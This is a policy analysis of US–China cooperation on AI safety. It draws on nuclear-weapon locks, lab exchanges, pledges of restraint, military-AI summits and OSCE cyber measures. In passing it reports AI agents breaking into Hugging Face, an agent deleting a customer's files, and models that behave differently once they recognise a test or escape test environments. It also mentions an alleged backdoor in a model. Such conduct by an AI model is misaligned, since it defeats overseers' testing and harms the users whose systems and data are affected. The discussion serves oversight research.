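A government that lets a rival test its models will usually want something in return, but helping a rival with safety can be worthwhile even without getting anything back. The United States, for example, had its own reasons to want locks on Soviet nuclear weapons, because a missile fired by a Soviet officer without orders could have killed Americans. However, it is hard to explain how to make a dangerous technology safer without revealing something about the technology itself.

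### Locks on nuclear weapons

A *permissive action link* is a coded lock in a nuclear weapon's arming circuits. The troops who hold the weapon cannot set it off until higher command sends them the code. The United States wanted such locks partly because it kept bombs in Europe on aircraft that allied pilots flew. In 1960 visiting members of Congress found some of these planes on alert with a single American sentry. President Kennedy ordered locks for the American weapons in Europe in June 1962.

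That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan, and American officials hoped that Moscow would copy them. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets. The useful idea was to put a combination lock in the circuit and keep the combination somewhere else, and Soviet engineers could work out the rest. They later fitted coded locks of their own, though it is hard to know how much the American example influenced them.

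Later locks were much harder to share. Designers bury them inside the weapon, so that a thief would have to take it apart to bypass them, and some locks disable the weapon after a few wrong codes. An American engineer who helps another country build in such a lock has to know how that country's warhead works, and may reveal how American warheads work. After September 2001 the United States wanted Pakistan to guard its weapons better. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in 2007 that Washington had spent almost $100 million on help such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and training, but had decided against sharing the locks. Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might hide a switch for disabling their bombs.

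### American help for Russian laboratories

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia inherited roughly 600 tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium outside its weapons. Soviet security had been good at keeping foreigners out but was less prepared for unpaid employees taking material home. Many buildings had no radiation detectors at the exits, and staff kept inventories on paper.

The directors of American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other's sites in February 1992. Their scientists began with joint physics experiments that required no weapon secrets, and by 1994 they had moved on to protecting nuclear material. The United States paid for detectors, steel doors, cameras and computerised inventories. In December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement that let specialists exchange technical information on the safety and security of the warheads themselves.

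By the end of 2006 the US Energy Department had spent about $1.3 billion on securing nuclear material in Russia and other countries, according to a 2007 audit by the Government Accountability Office. The department reported 175 buildings as secure, but the auditors pointed out that it counted some after only the first, limited improvements. American officials wanted to check how the money had been used, but Russia kept them out of some of its most sensitive sites, including plants that assemble warheads.

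The work ended in stages. By 2012 Russia could pay for its own security and no longer wanted to receive aid, so it let the main agreement lapse in 2013. The United States suspended much of the remaining scientific contact after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. That December Russia told American officials that it would stop accepting their help at most of its nuclear sites.

The United States and Russia, former enemies, worked together for two decades at some of their most secret sites. But Russia in the 1990s was short of money and on fairly good terms with Washington, and neither is true of China today.

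### The shorter exchange with China

American laboratories began a similar exchange with Chinese weapons scientists in the mid-1990s. Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory until 1997, describes China in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) as a latecomer to nuclear science, power and safety that was eager to learn. In 1998 the two sides demonstrated equipment for guarding and counting nuclear material at an institute near Beijing.

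The exchange ended the following year. A congressional committee under Christopher Cox, set up in June 1998, accused China of stealing the designs of advanced American warheads. In March 1999 Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist whom investigators suspected of spying. Prosecutors never showed that Lee had passed secrets to China, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted data. The best-known alleged theft also predated the exchange. Even so, few officials would now defend scientists' meetings with their Chinese colleagues.

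Rebuilding the contacts took more than a decade. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) summarises a Stanford University programme that ran from 2014 to 2020 and whose topics included security against nuclear terrorism. The two governments jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. Strategic competition has since derailed official work on the subject, according to the American non-profit NTI (2026). Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

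### Ding's explanation

*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, compares such cases and argues that a leading state often wants its rival's weapons to be safer, but that whether it can help depends on the technology. A state can share a simple device by describing it in a speech or a sketch. A complex device depends on know-how that engineers have trouble writing down, so engineers from both states have to work together, which exposes more of each state's secrets. Scientists who already know each other are better at finding what they can safely discuss. American and Russian scientists had been in contact for nearly three years when their governments agreed to discuss warhead safety. The exchange with Chinese scientists was newer, and the United States did not share its nuclear weapon locks with China.

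There are only a few cases, and politics could account for several of them. Washington trusted Moscow more than usual in 1994, and the spying scandal would probably have ended the Chinese exchange whatever its subject. The early locks are better evidence for Ding's argument, because McNaughton spoke about them only weeks after the Cuban missile crisis. If good relations mattered most, the United States should have been more willing to share this technology with China in the 1990s than with the Soviet Union in 1962.

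RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the same history to argue that later cooperation on AI may depend on experts meeting now. Some AI safety technology is easier to share than warhead technology because a developer can send an exact copy of a safety program abroad. Sharing a new training method for very large models is more like sharing the later locks, because engineers learn much of how to make it work by trial and error, and the quickest way to teach it is to look at the other side's model.

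### Which safety work also makes models more capable

Bucknall and colleagues look for AI safety work that rivals could do together at low risk. They list four dangers: the work could advance AI in general, help the rival more, expose other secrets, or be used by a partner to do harm. They then assess four areas of work for these dangers.

| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
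|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Unlikely | Little, if limited to facts both sides know | Possible, especially with chips and data centres | A hidden flaw could let a partner fake compliance |
| Shared protocols and good practice | Unlikely | Little | Little, if sensitive subjects are left out | Not directly, but a state can slant a standard its own way |
| Shared software and computers | Possible | Little, since all partners have them | Depends on what they are built on | High: misuse or hidden flaws |
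| Evaluations | Only indirectly | Possible, through ways of drawing out abilities | High for cyber and weapons tests | Low for shared questions, higher for joint tests |

They consider verification and protocols the easiest areas for rivals to cooperate on, though they don't rule out the other two. They assessed only risk and did not try to measure how much good each kind of work would do. Cooperation may well make the least difference on the safest topics.

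Some aspects of *evaluation methods* are safer to share than others. Testing a model does not improve it, but testers try to get the best performance they can, and rivals may find their techniques useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which raised scores on many tasks and which some developers have since added to their standing instructions. A scored test of a dangerous ability can also guide anyone trying to build that ability. General problems are safer to discuss, such as test questions that have leaked into a model's training data and inflated its score. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested two more at a Brookings event covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026): how to test systems that behave differently once they recognise a test, and how to build test environments that models can't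 escape.

Sharing *incident data* probably gives a rival the least capability. A report that an agent deleted a customer's files would hardly help it train a better agent. Existing public databases rely on news stories, so they miss accidents that the press never reports. Bucknall and colleagues would start with a common definition of an incident and rules on who should learn what. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed starting with incidents that are already public, which would let the two sides practise without disclosing anything new. The sensitive reports are those that expose an unrepaired fault.

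*Safeguards against misuse* include filters that block dangerous requests and monitors that watch what a model does. These safeguards mostly restrict a model, so a rival gains little power by copying them. However, an exact description can help criminals get past them. Nobody yet has reliable safeguards for open-weight models, and Brookings thinks a joint approach would help.

Defensive tools are much harder to share. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, finds software flaws that an attacker could exploit. Anthropic let about 150 organisations in 15 countries use it to protect their systems. None was Chinese, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, according to Brookings.

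*Alignment research* tries to make models do what their developers intend, and *interpretability research* tries to work out what is going on inside them. Bucknall and colleagues do not assess either as a separate area, but they mention the best example of safety research that also makes models more capable, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. In this method, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they prefer. This makes the model less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes it better at following instructions and so more useful for almost everything, including military staff work. A method for detecting when a model is hiding something would add less capability, although a developer that understood why its model failed could also use that knowledge to improve it. Alignment and interpretability techniques therefore have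 to be judged individually.

Securing model weights is the closest AI equivalent to putting a lock on a bomb. A criminal group that stole a powerful Chinese model could use it against Americans. Bucknall and colleagues suggest joint standards for encrypting weights and for letting outsiders check a developer's security without seeing the weights, much as countries agree on encryption standards but build their own systems. Developers would still keep their defences secret. Intelligence agencies may object anyway, because security that stops thieves would also stop their own spies. The standards would not protect weights that a company has chosen to publish.

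### A technique that makes models 25% safer

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, offers a rule of thumb for deciding whether to share a safety technique with a rival. If the technique would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. The figures are illustrative, and the rule leaves some questions open.

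Suppose a state shares a safety technique that reduces serious accidents per use of a rival's model by 25%. If the rival uses the model a third more often because it is safer, it will have as many accidents as before, because 0.75 × 1.33 is about 1. Whether sharing reduces the total number of accidents therefore depends partly on whether fear of accidents was limiting the rival's use.

The 2% also matters more when the gap between rivals is small. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 15% behind American ones on benchmark scores early in 2026 and about 3% behind in October. If "2% more capable" means a 2% higher score, the technique would have closed about a ninth of the first gap and would close nearly two thirds of the second. Ten such techniques would make a model about 22% more capable and cut accidents by 94%, if their effects multiplied.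 Many people would still consider that a good trade-off.

A developer can measure the capability half of the rule by training a model with and without the technique. The safety half is harder to measure. If the technique cut serious failures from four in a million uses to three, a developer would need tens of millions of trials of each version to be reasonably sure of the difference. In practice, developers use easier measures, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests, and these may not track the rare disasters that governments care about.

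Sharing safety technology can also improve a rival's weapons. A technique that stops a military drone from attacking the wrong target makes the drone both safer and more effective. The CNAS paper raised this drawback about helping rivals test their systems. The early nuclear locks had less of this problem because they made it harder for a Soviet officer to use a bomb without permission but did not improve the bomb's power or accuracy.

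Sheehan's rule works best for techniques that prevent accidents with effects abroad, that add little to military performance, and that the rival would not soon discover for itself. Sharing something the rival is about to find anyway gives away little but also achieves little. Sheehan suggests discussing broader approaches to testing when direct technical exchange looks too risky.

### What the two countries share now

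Most sharing happens without any government arranging it. Researchers publish papers that anyone can read, and American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than those from any other two countries. Bucknall and colleagues found that in AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the leading source of co-authors for American researchers, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Developers also share software across borders. Xiao writes that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face could use the model without a treaty or hotline because its developer had already published it.

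Scientists have also tried to agree on what to study. More than 100 academics, AI company staff and government representatives from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025. The meeting led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which sorts research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and controlling them after release. The document combines existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and was revised after several rounds of comments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) followed in August, with contributors from Shanghai AI Lab, the UK's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office.

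A list of priorities reveals no secrets, which is probably why people from so many places could agree on it. It doesn't commit anyone to do the research or share the results.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together smaller groups of senior scientists, mainly from China and the West. At the 2024 meeting in Venice, participants proposed cooperating on verification research. Xiao complains that Chinese and American researchers now have fewer chances to meet, and wants online platforms or meetings in third countries. Some researchers fear that joining a good-faith discussion could make later travel harder.

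Official exchange has barely begun. On the American side, Bessent expects an exchange of testing methods. But the September statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* promise only to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and EconoTimes noted in mid-November that China's public summary did not list testing. It isn't clear that any testing methods have been exchanged.

Legal limits may further narrow what rivals share. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, and it still limits Mythos to approved American users. China's commerce and science ministries have proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The ministries say they want to allow normal international exchanges, but Chinese scientists might still reasonably seek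 legal advice before sending code to American colleagues.

Another obstacle is the fear that shared technology contains a backdoor. Xiao recounts that Alibaba stopped its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in it. Pakistan had the same fear about American locks for nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing shared verification tools in the open and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw. That would work less well for tools that have to stay secret.

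### Helping a reckless rival

RAND warns that by making Chinese AI safer, the United States might also help China advance it, and suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management and incident reporting instead. Critics can add that if unreliable models are what keeps a rival from using AI in its armed forces or power grid, a country that helps make them reliable removes that obstacle. The distillation dispute strengthens this fear.

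But the argument fits a cautious rival better than a reckless one. If a government waits until its systems are safe, help with safety will let it use them sooner. The help speeds up a government less if it would have used unsafe systems anyway, and it also reduces accidents. American officials who describe China as reckless therefore have a weaker case for withholding safety techniques than those who think it is careful. But officials may not know which description is right, and the answer may differ between a Chinese company, a ministry and the armed forces.

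Sheehan doesn't expect either side to trust the other's promises, but thinks specialists can often tell in technical talks whether their counterparts have worked seriously on a risk. An official can easily say that China takes loss of control "very seriously", but it is much harder to answer an hour of questions about tests one hasn't done. Good answers show understanding, but they don't prove that anyone will act on it.

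Withholding safety techniques also has limited value. Sheehan notes that Chinese researchers have been very inventive with far less computing power, and that future breakthroughs in safety may come from them. The United States could withhold a technique for a few months and then find a better one in a Chinese paper. It would have gained little from the delay if a Chinese model had caused a serious accident in the meantime.

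## Pledges of restraint and military AI talks

Besides sharing safety work, a government can promise not to do something its rival fears. A pledge of restraint limits conduct, so it goes slightly beyond confidence-building in the narrow sense. But an unverified pledge binds a state only as long as the state wants to keep it, and the rival mainly learns about the state's intentions.

### When an unverified promise is worth believing

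A hostile state loses nothing by making a promise it can break in secret. Suppose it would gain 10 units by breaking a pledge but lose 15 in trust and retaliation if exposed. It then benefits from breaking the pledge whenever the chance of exposure is below two thirds. If outsiders would almost certainly notice a violation, a hostile state has to either keep the pledge or refuse to make it.

A pledge of restraint has to be specific, because a government that promises to use a weapon "responsibly" can claim afterwards that whatever it did was responsible. A pledge is more believable if orders to the armed forces or a new law soon follow, since these are harder to reverse than a speech and foreign observers may see them carried out. It is also more likely to last if the rival can make the same promise while giving up about as much.

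### Tactical nuclear weapons in 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would bring home and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, about 2,000 artillery shells and missile warheads. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Bush ordered strategic bombers off alert, and their crews stood down the next day. The Soviet Union was falling apart after a failed coup in August, with thousands of tactical nuclear weapons spread across its republics, and a treaty would have taken years. Bush asked Gorbachev to take similar steps, and Gorbachev announced them on 5 October. Yeltsin announced further steps in January 1992.

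The two sides withdrew well over 10,000 weapons under these *presidential nuclear initiatives*, according to outside estimates. The promises named types of weapon, orders followed at once, and each side could match the other. Both armies also had less use for nuclear artillery after the Warsaw Pact dissolved, so the promises were a smaller sacrifice than one might infer from the numbers.

Outsiders could see some of the withdrawals but could not count the warheads Russia dismantled. In 2004 an American official said Russia had not entirely kept its promises about ground-launched weapons. The Russian foreign ministry replied that the initiatives were gestures of goodwill rather than obligations. Neither government could prove its case without inspections or an agreed count.

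### No-first-use and nuclear tests

On the day of its first nuclear test, in October 1964, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time or under any circumstances". The wording is clear, but other states would see China break the promise only when a weapon exploded. The Soviet Union made a similar pledge in 1982. After German reunification, researchers found East German records of exercises in which Warsaw Pact staff practised using nuclear weapons early in a war. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993.

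A state can make a no-first-use pledge more believable by how it stores and deploys its nuclear weapons. China has made such a pledge, and it long kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which made a sudden first strike harder. The Pentagon now reports that China is building many more missile silos and keeping some forces at higher readiness. These changes don't break the pledge, since China may only want to retaliate faster, but they remove a reason to believe it.

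Promises to stop nuclear tests are much easier to check from abroad, because seismometers can detect an underground explosion of one kiloton almost anywhere. The Soviet halt of 1985 ended after 18 months because the United States did not match it. The new halt that Gorbachev announced in October 1991 went better. France followed in April 1992, and that autumn Congress passed a law stopping American tests for nine months, a pause that President Clinton later extended. When France resumed testing in 1995, the tests were widely known, and consumers in several countries boycotted French wine.

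The moratoria were less clear about very small explosions. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably conducting tests that produced some nuclear yield. Russia denied this. A moratorium is also easy to withdraw. In October 2025 Trump said he had told officials to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries.

### The anti-satellite pledge

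In April 2022, five months after Russia blew up one of its own satellites, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. Anyone with a suitable radar can track the debris from such a test, so a state could not break this promise unnoticed. That December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make the same commitment.

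By late 2023, 37 states had made the pledge, including Canada, Japan, Britain and all the members of the European Union. Russia, China and India, the only countries besides the United States that had ever destroyed a satellite with a missile, did not join. India abstained on the resolution. Russia and China voted against it and objected that the pledge left the United States free to develop and keep anti-satellite weapons.

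The objection was reasonable, because the United States had destroyed satellites in 1985 and 2008 and already knew that its missiles worked, so it gave up little by stopping. A country still developing anti-satellite missiles would give up more. An American pledge to stop some kind of AI experiment could meet the same objection if American companies had already learned what they needed from it.

### Declarations and summits on military AI

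In February 2023 the United States published a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The final version, released that November, commits endorsing states to legal reviews, operator training, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. It omits the February draft's provision on human control over nuclear weapons. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not.

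A foreign government would struggle to catch an endorser breaking most of these commitments. It might see a drone hit the wrong building but not know whether the drone's owner had tested it badly or been unlucky. The declaration probably does more to spread good practice among American allies than to reassure American rivals.

The Netherlands and South Korea have tried to bring the United States and China together through a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Both countries endorsed the outcome of the 2023 summit in The Hague, while the United States did but China did not endorse the outcome of the 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. Neither endorsed the document from the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

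Waldersee (2026) reports in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that only 35 of the 85 states at A Coruña signed the declaration on the day. The signatories agreed to 20 non-binding principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and sharing information on national oversight "where consistent with national security". The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 endorsers, including three nuclear-armed states (Britain, France and Pakistan).

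Delegates gave Waldersee several reasons for the low number. Some blamed tension between the United States and Europe. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want rules but fear limiting themselves while their adversaries do not. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. About two weeks later, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration in New Delhi calling for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. It contained no concrete commitments to regulate the technology, according to AFP's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). Wide support for a declaration without such commitments fits Afina's explanation, though the New Delhi summit was not about military AI.

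The table sets these summits beside two UN votes from December 2025.

| Text | States in favour | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague summit, 2023 | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul summit, 2024 | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | 167 | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118 | Against | Abstained |
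| A Coruña summit, 2026 | 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| New Delhi summit on AI in general, 2026 | 86 | Signed | Signed |

The resolution on military AI did little more than arrange three days of informal talks in Geneva. Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi joined the United States in opposing it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Klare (2025) notes in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024. In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States said it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" but welcomed discussion elsewhere. Its vote is therefore better evidence of the administration's view of the UN than of its plans for military AI.

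The United States stayed away from the June 2026 Geneva talks on military AI. Klare (2026) writes in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that participants considered measures ranging from a ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia rejected any binding measure, and participants agreed on little except that further talks would be useful.

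### The Geneva meeting of May 2024

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. Chhabra and Center worked on technology policy but were not engineers, which may be why Brookings describes them as technical experts while Asia Society describes them as generalists.

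When one side sends specialists and the other sends diplomats, the meeting can fail even if everyone behaves well. Suppose an American specialist asks how Chinese developers check whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. A Chinese diplomat who has never seen such a test can only read out a prepared position, and will then probably turn to a subject he knows, such as American limits on chip sales. The Americans have no authority to discuss chips, so they also give a prepared answer, and each side leaves believing the other was not serious.

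The public accounts of the meeting suggest something similar. China complained about American restrictions on its AI industry, and the White House said it had brought up China's misuse of AI. The two sides announced no joint work and no second meeting.

Sending only engineers would not have solved the problem, because engineers cannot make promises for their governments. Brookings wants each delegation to include both senior officials and specialists. In July 2026, Brookings reported a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders, to the new dialogue. The analyst Paul Triolo replied that sending him would help only if both sides also brought people who understand cyber operations, intelligence and AI laboratories.

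### Human control over nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, six months after the Geneva meeting, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Brookings argues that each government already thought the policy sensible for its own reasons, and that they negotiated only when and how to announce it.

If that is right, the statement changed neither country's plans, but it could still be useful. An American planner worried that China might automate its nuclear forces now had Xi's word that it would not, and Chinese officers could cite their own leader against anyone who proposed it. However, neither side can verify that the other is keeping its word, because the software that passes a launch order is among the most secret that any state owns.

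The statement also covers only the final decision. Nuclear command systems also include the sensors that detect an attack, the computers that interpret their data and the links that carry orders. If an AI system wrongly reports 200 incoming missiles and recommends a response within six minutes, and the president approves it, the decision still counts as human-controlled under the Lima statement.

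The second UN resolution in the table goes further, demanding human control and oversight of the whole command system. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming this. RSIS found that none of these states voted for it. Russia said that the nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command, and China, which abstained, gave similar reasons. The three Western states probably wanted to stay free to use AI in warning and planning, and to keep other states from setting the terms. They were not defending automatic launches, since all three had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of every action critical to the use of nuclear weapons.

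### The Shenzhen understanding

After the Shenzhen summit of November 2026, Bessent described a broader understanding between Trump and Xi that covered military decisions in general, though his account of its scope varied. Lawder and Chiacu quote him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but also that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later in the interview, he said that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that picks its own target in the middle of a battle would violate the first version but perhaps not the other two.

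No written statement released after the talks included the understanding, according to a November 2026 Voice of America report, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*. In its account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). That wording is close to what Beijing had already said in September and does not mention military operations. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

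Even a written text would have to define human involvement. Diplomats have argued about this for more than ten years in UN talks on *autonomous weapons*, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. Some states want "meaningful human control", while others think the amount of control should depend on the circumstances. By 2025 most supported "context-appropriate human control and judgment", according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). The United States considered the phrase useful guidance but not a legal requirement, and India and Israel questioned whether it would apply to a weapon's design as well as its use. In November 2026, American and Russian opposition led to a weaker agreement that left open whether future rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree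 to more talks* (2026).

American forces used an AI system called Maven to help identify targets in Iran in 2026. An officer who has an hour to study each target such a system suggests is clearly making the decision, while one who approves 80 targets an hour has 45 seconds for each. Both practices satisfy Bessent's wording, and a foreign government watching the strikes could not tell which one was in use.

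### What a pledge on frontier development could say

The leaders' statements concern the use of AI, but governments could also make pledges about how their companies develop and release frontier models. The table lists some possible pledges, starting with those whose violation a rival could most easily detect.

| A government promises that its companies will not | What a rival could observe | Main difficulty |
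|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights of a model that scores above a set level on named dangerous tasks | Nearly everything, because it can download the model and run the tests | Most of the burden falls on Chinese developers |
| Sell access to a frontier model before publishing results from named tests | A missing report, but not a false one | Developers can test carelessly |
| Train a model above 10²⁶ operations without testing it at set points | Very little, unless someone leaks | The tests take place inside the company |
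| Start any run above a set size for six months | Perhaps a large run, after the developer releases the model | Developers can hide or split runs |
| Use an untested model inside the company | Almost nothing | The model never leaves the building |

A pledge not to publish certain weights resembles the anti-satellite pledge in that the forbidden act is public and irreversible. The pledge should name the tests that decide which weights it covers, the effort testers must put in and the date on which the result counts. These terms matter because the same model scores higher on dangerous tasks when testers try harder. A model might also pass every test on the day of its release and turn out to be dangerous a year later, when users have found better ways to draw out its abilities.

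Making the pledges equally demanding for both countries is harder. The strongest American models are closed, so a promise to limit open weights would have little effect on American companies, while Chinese companies have built much of their business on open models. Brookings warns that Beijing would see pressure on open models as an attempt to hold back its industry, and notes that Washington encourages American companies to publish weights. Fairer pledges might combine restraint on dangerous open weights with tests of closed models before any company sells access to them. Brookings opposes trading concessions in this way, but each government could announce both promises for its own reasons, as Biden and Xi did with their pledge in Lima.

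Governments can make their companies keep pledges of restraint. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government restricted foreign access to it, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public. The order was an export control rather than a safety pledge, but it showed that the US government can stop a release within days and that such action is publicly visible. A company that delays training voluntarily does not give rival states this kind of evidence about its government.

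A pledge not to train without tests would address the danger earlier, before a finished model exists for anyone to steal or misuse. But a rival couldn't tell from outside whether the developer had run the tests, because the data centre would look equally busy either way. The rival would be most likely to learn of skipped tests from an employee who talked to a journalist or an official. Such a leak is more likely in California than in Beijing, so Chinese leaders would have more reason to believe an American pledge than Americans would have to believe a Chinese one.

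## What cyber confidence-building shows about general-purpose software

A promise to test AI models is hard to check because outsiders can observe little about software. Negotiators designed most older confidence-building measures for tanks, ships and missiles, which are much easier to observe. Cyber operations are a closer comparison for AI because they also involve software, and states have spent more than ten years trying to build confidence about it.

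### Why the older measures fit tanks and missiles

Inspectors can count tanks, so European governments could require notice of any exercise involving at least 250 of them. Satellites can photograph tanks, so a neighbour could check the notice against the pictures. The government that sent the notice also commanded the tank crews. Factories built tanks slowly enough that data exchanged once a year stayed roughly accurate until the next exchange. Tanks have no civilian use, so an unexplained column near a border gave neighbours a clear reason to ask questions.

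A trained AI model lacks most of these features. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, and a link carrying 10 gigabits a second can copy it in about 13 minutes. The model usually belongs to a private company, which can adapt it to summarise intelligence reports, pick targets or review contracts. Shoker and colleagues (2024) argue that possessing such a technology does not reveal how a state intends to use it, and that lying is easier when the technology gives little evidence of planned wrongdoing.

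The data centres that train and run these models have more in common with tanks.

| | Tanks and missiles | Hacking tools | Trained models | Large AI data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders count them? | Yes | No | No | Roughly, from chip sales and power supply |
| Can outsiders see them? | Usually | Rarely, before an attack | Only after release | Yes |
| Who owns them? | Armed forces | Armed forces, spy agencies, companies, criminals | Mostly companies | Mostly companies |
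| How long do they take to make? | Months or years | Hours to years; seconds to copy | Months to train; minutes to copy | Months or years |
| Do they have a single use? | Yes | Often not | No | No |

Advanced chips are scarce, and few developers can afford enough of them to train a frontier model. A government therefore has a short list of companies and sites to ask about, even if it cannot tell what they are doing.

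### Why states cannot count hacking tools

*The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025) explains why cyber inspections have never begun. Inspectors would first need a definition of a cyber weapon, but defenders look for weak points in their own networks with many of the same programs that attackers use. Inspectors would also need access to secret systems. If a government showed them a software flaw that only it knew about, a rival state could repair or exploit it.

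Some attackers use hardly any special tools. They enter through an ordinary remote-access service and use the administration programs already on the computer. Their skill matters more than any file an inspector could find. Budgets are also a poor guide, because the same staff and software can serve attack, defence and spying. Pleil thinks, however, that recruitment and contracts might reveal trends.

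For these reasons, and because governments have shown little will to try, states have adopted cyber measures without any means of verification.

### The OSCE's sixteen measures

The 57 OSCE states, including the United States, Russia and Ukraine, adopted eleven voluntary cyber measures in 2013 and five more in 2016. Pleil graded how fully states carry out each measure.

| | What the measure asks of states | How far they do it |
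|---|---|---|
| 1 | Share views on cyber threats | Not widely |
| 2 | Let national agencies cooperate and exchange information | Too little data |
| 3 | Consult when an incident could cause tension | Widely, but only in exercises |
| 4 | Share steps taken to keep the internet open and secure | Not widely |
| 5 | Use the OSCE to exchange good practice | Widely |
| 6 | Have laws that let authorities cooperate against cybercrime | Widely; 85% have signed or ratified a convention on it |
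| 7 | Share national strategies and policies | Widely; over 200 documents by 2019 |
| 8 | Name contact points | All but one state |
| 9 | List national definitions of cyber terms | Widely; over 2,000 terms |
| 10 | Exchange views over the OSCE's secure network | Widely |
| 11 | Meet at least three times a year | Widely; usually four meetings |
| 12 | Hold regional workshops and exchanges | Not widely |
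| 13 | Practise using protected channels | Widely; nine message templates |
| 14 | Work with private companies | Widely, often for other reasons |
| 15 | Cooperate to protect critical infrastructure | Widely; 35 states have or are developing scales of incident severity |
| 16 | Encourage responsible reporting of software flaws | Not widely |

Pleil rates eleven of the sixteen measures as widely implemented, which makes the record look better than it is. States tested the consultation procedure in exercises in 2024 and 2025 but have never used it in a real case. Most states would probably have passed cybercrime laws without the measures, as Pleil acknowledges.

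The contact network is the clearest success. The OSCE reports that about 60% of the states had named a contact in 2015 and 98% had by 2024. In 2016, 48 states responded to the network's first test. The OSCE now runs two tests a year, and in the simplest kind each contact has 24 hours to confirm receipt. The contacts also meet in person, and a June 2026 OSCE meeting brought together 63 people from 41 states.

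States have used the network in real incidents too. The Czech Republic warned other states about attacks on hospitals during the Covid-19 pandemic, and since May 2022 Germany has shared information on major incidents, including one that hit an IT provider for German towns. Kazakhstan used it to ask another state for information during an incident. Only the Kazakh request might have gone to a state under suspicion, which is the hardest case for such a network.

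### From UN expert groups to a global directory

Six successive UN groups of experts, each with only 15 to 25 member states, discussed cyber security between 2004 and 2021. Their 2015 report set out eleven voluntary norms of behaviour and proposed a directory of national contacts. Working groups open to every UN member took over and agreed in 2022 to set up the directory.

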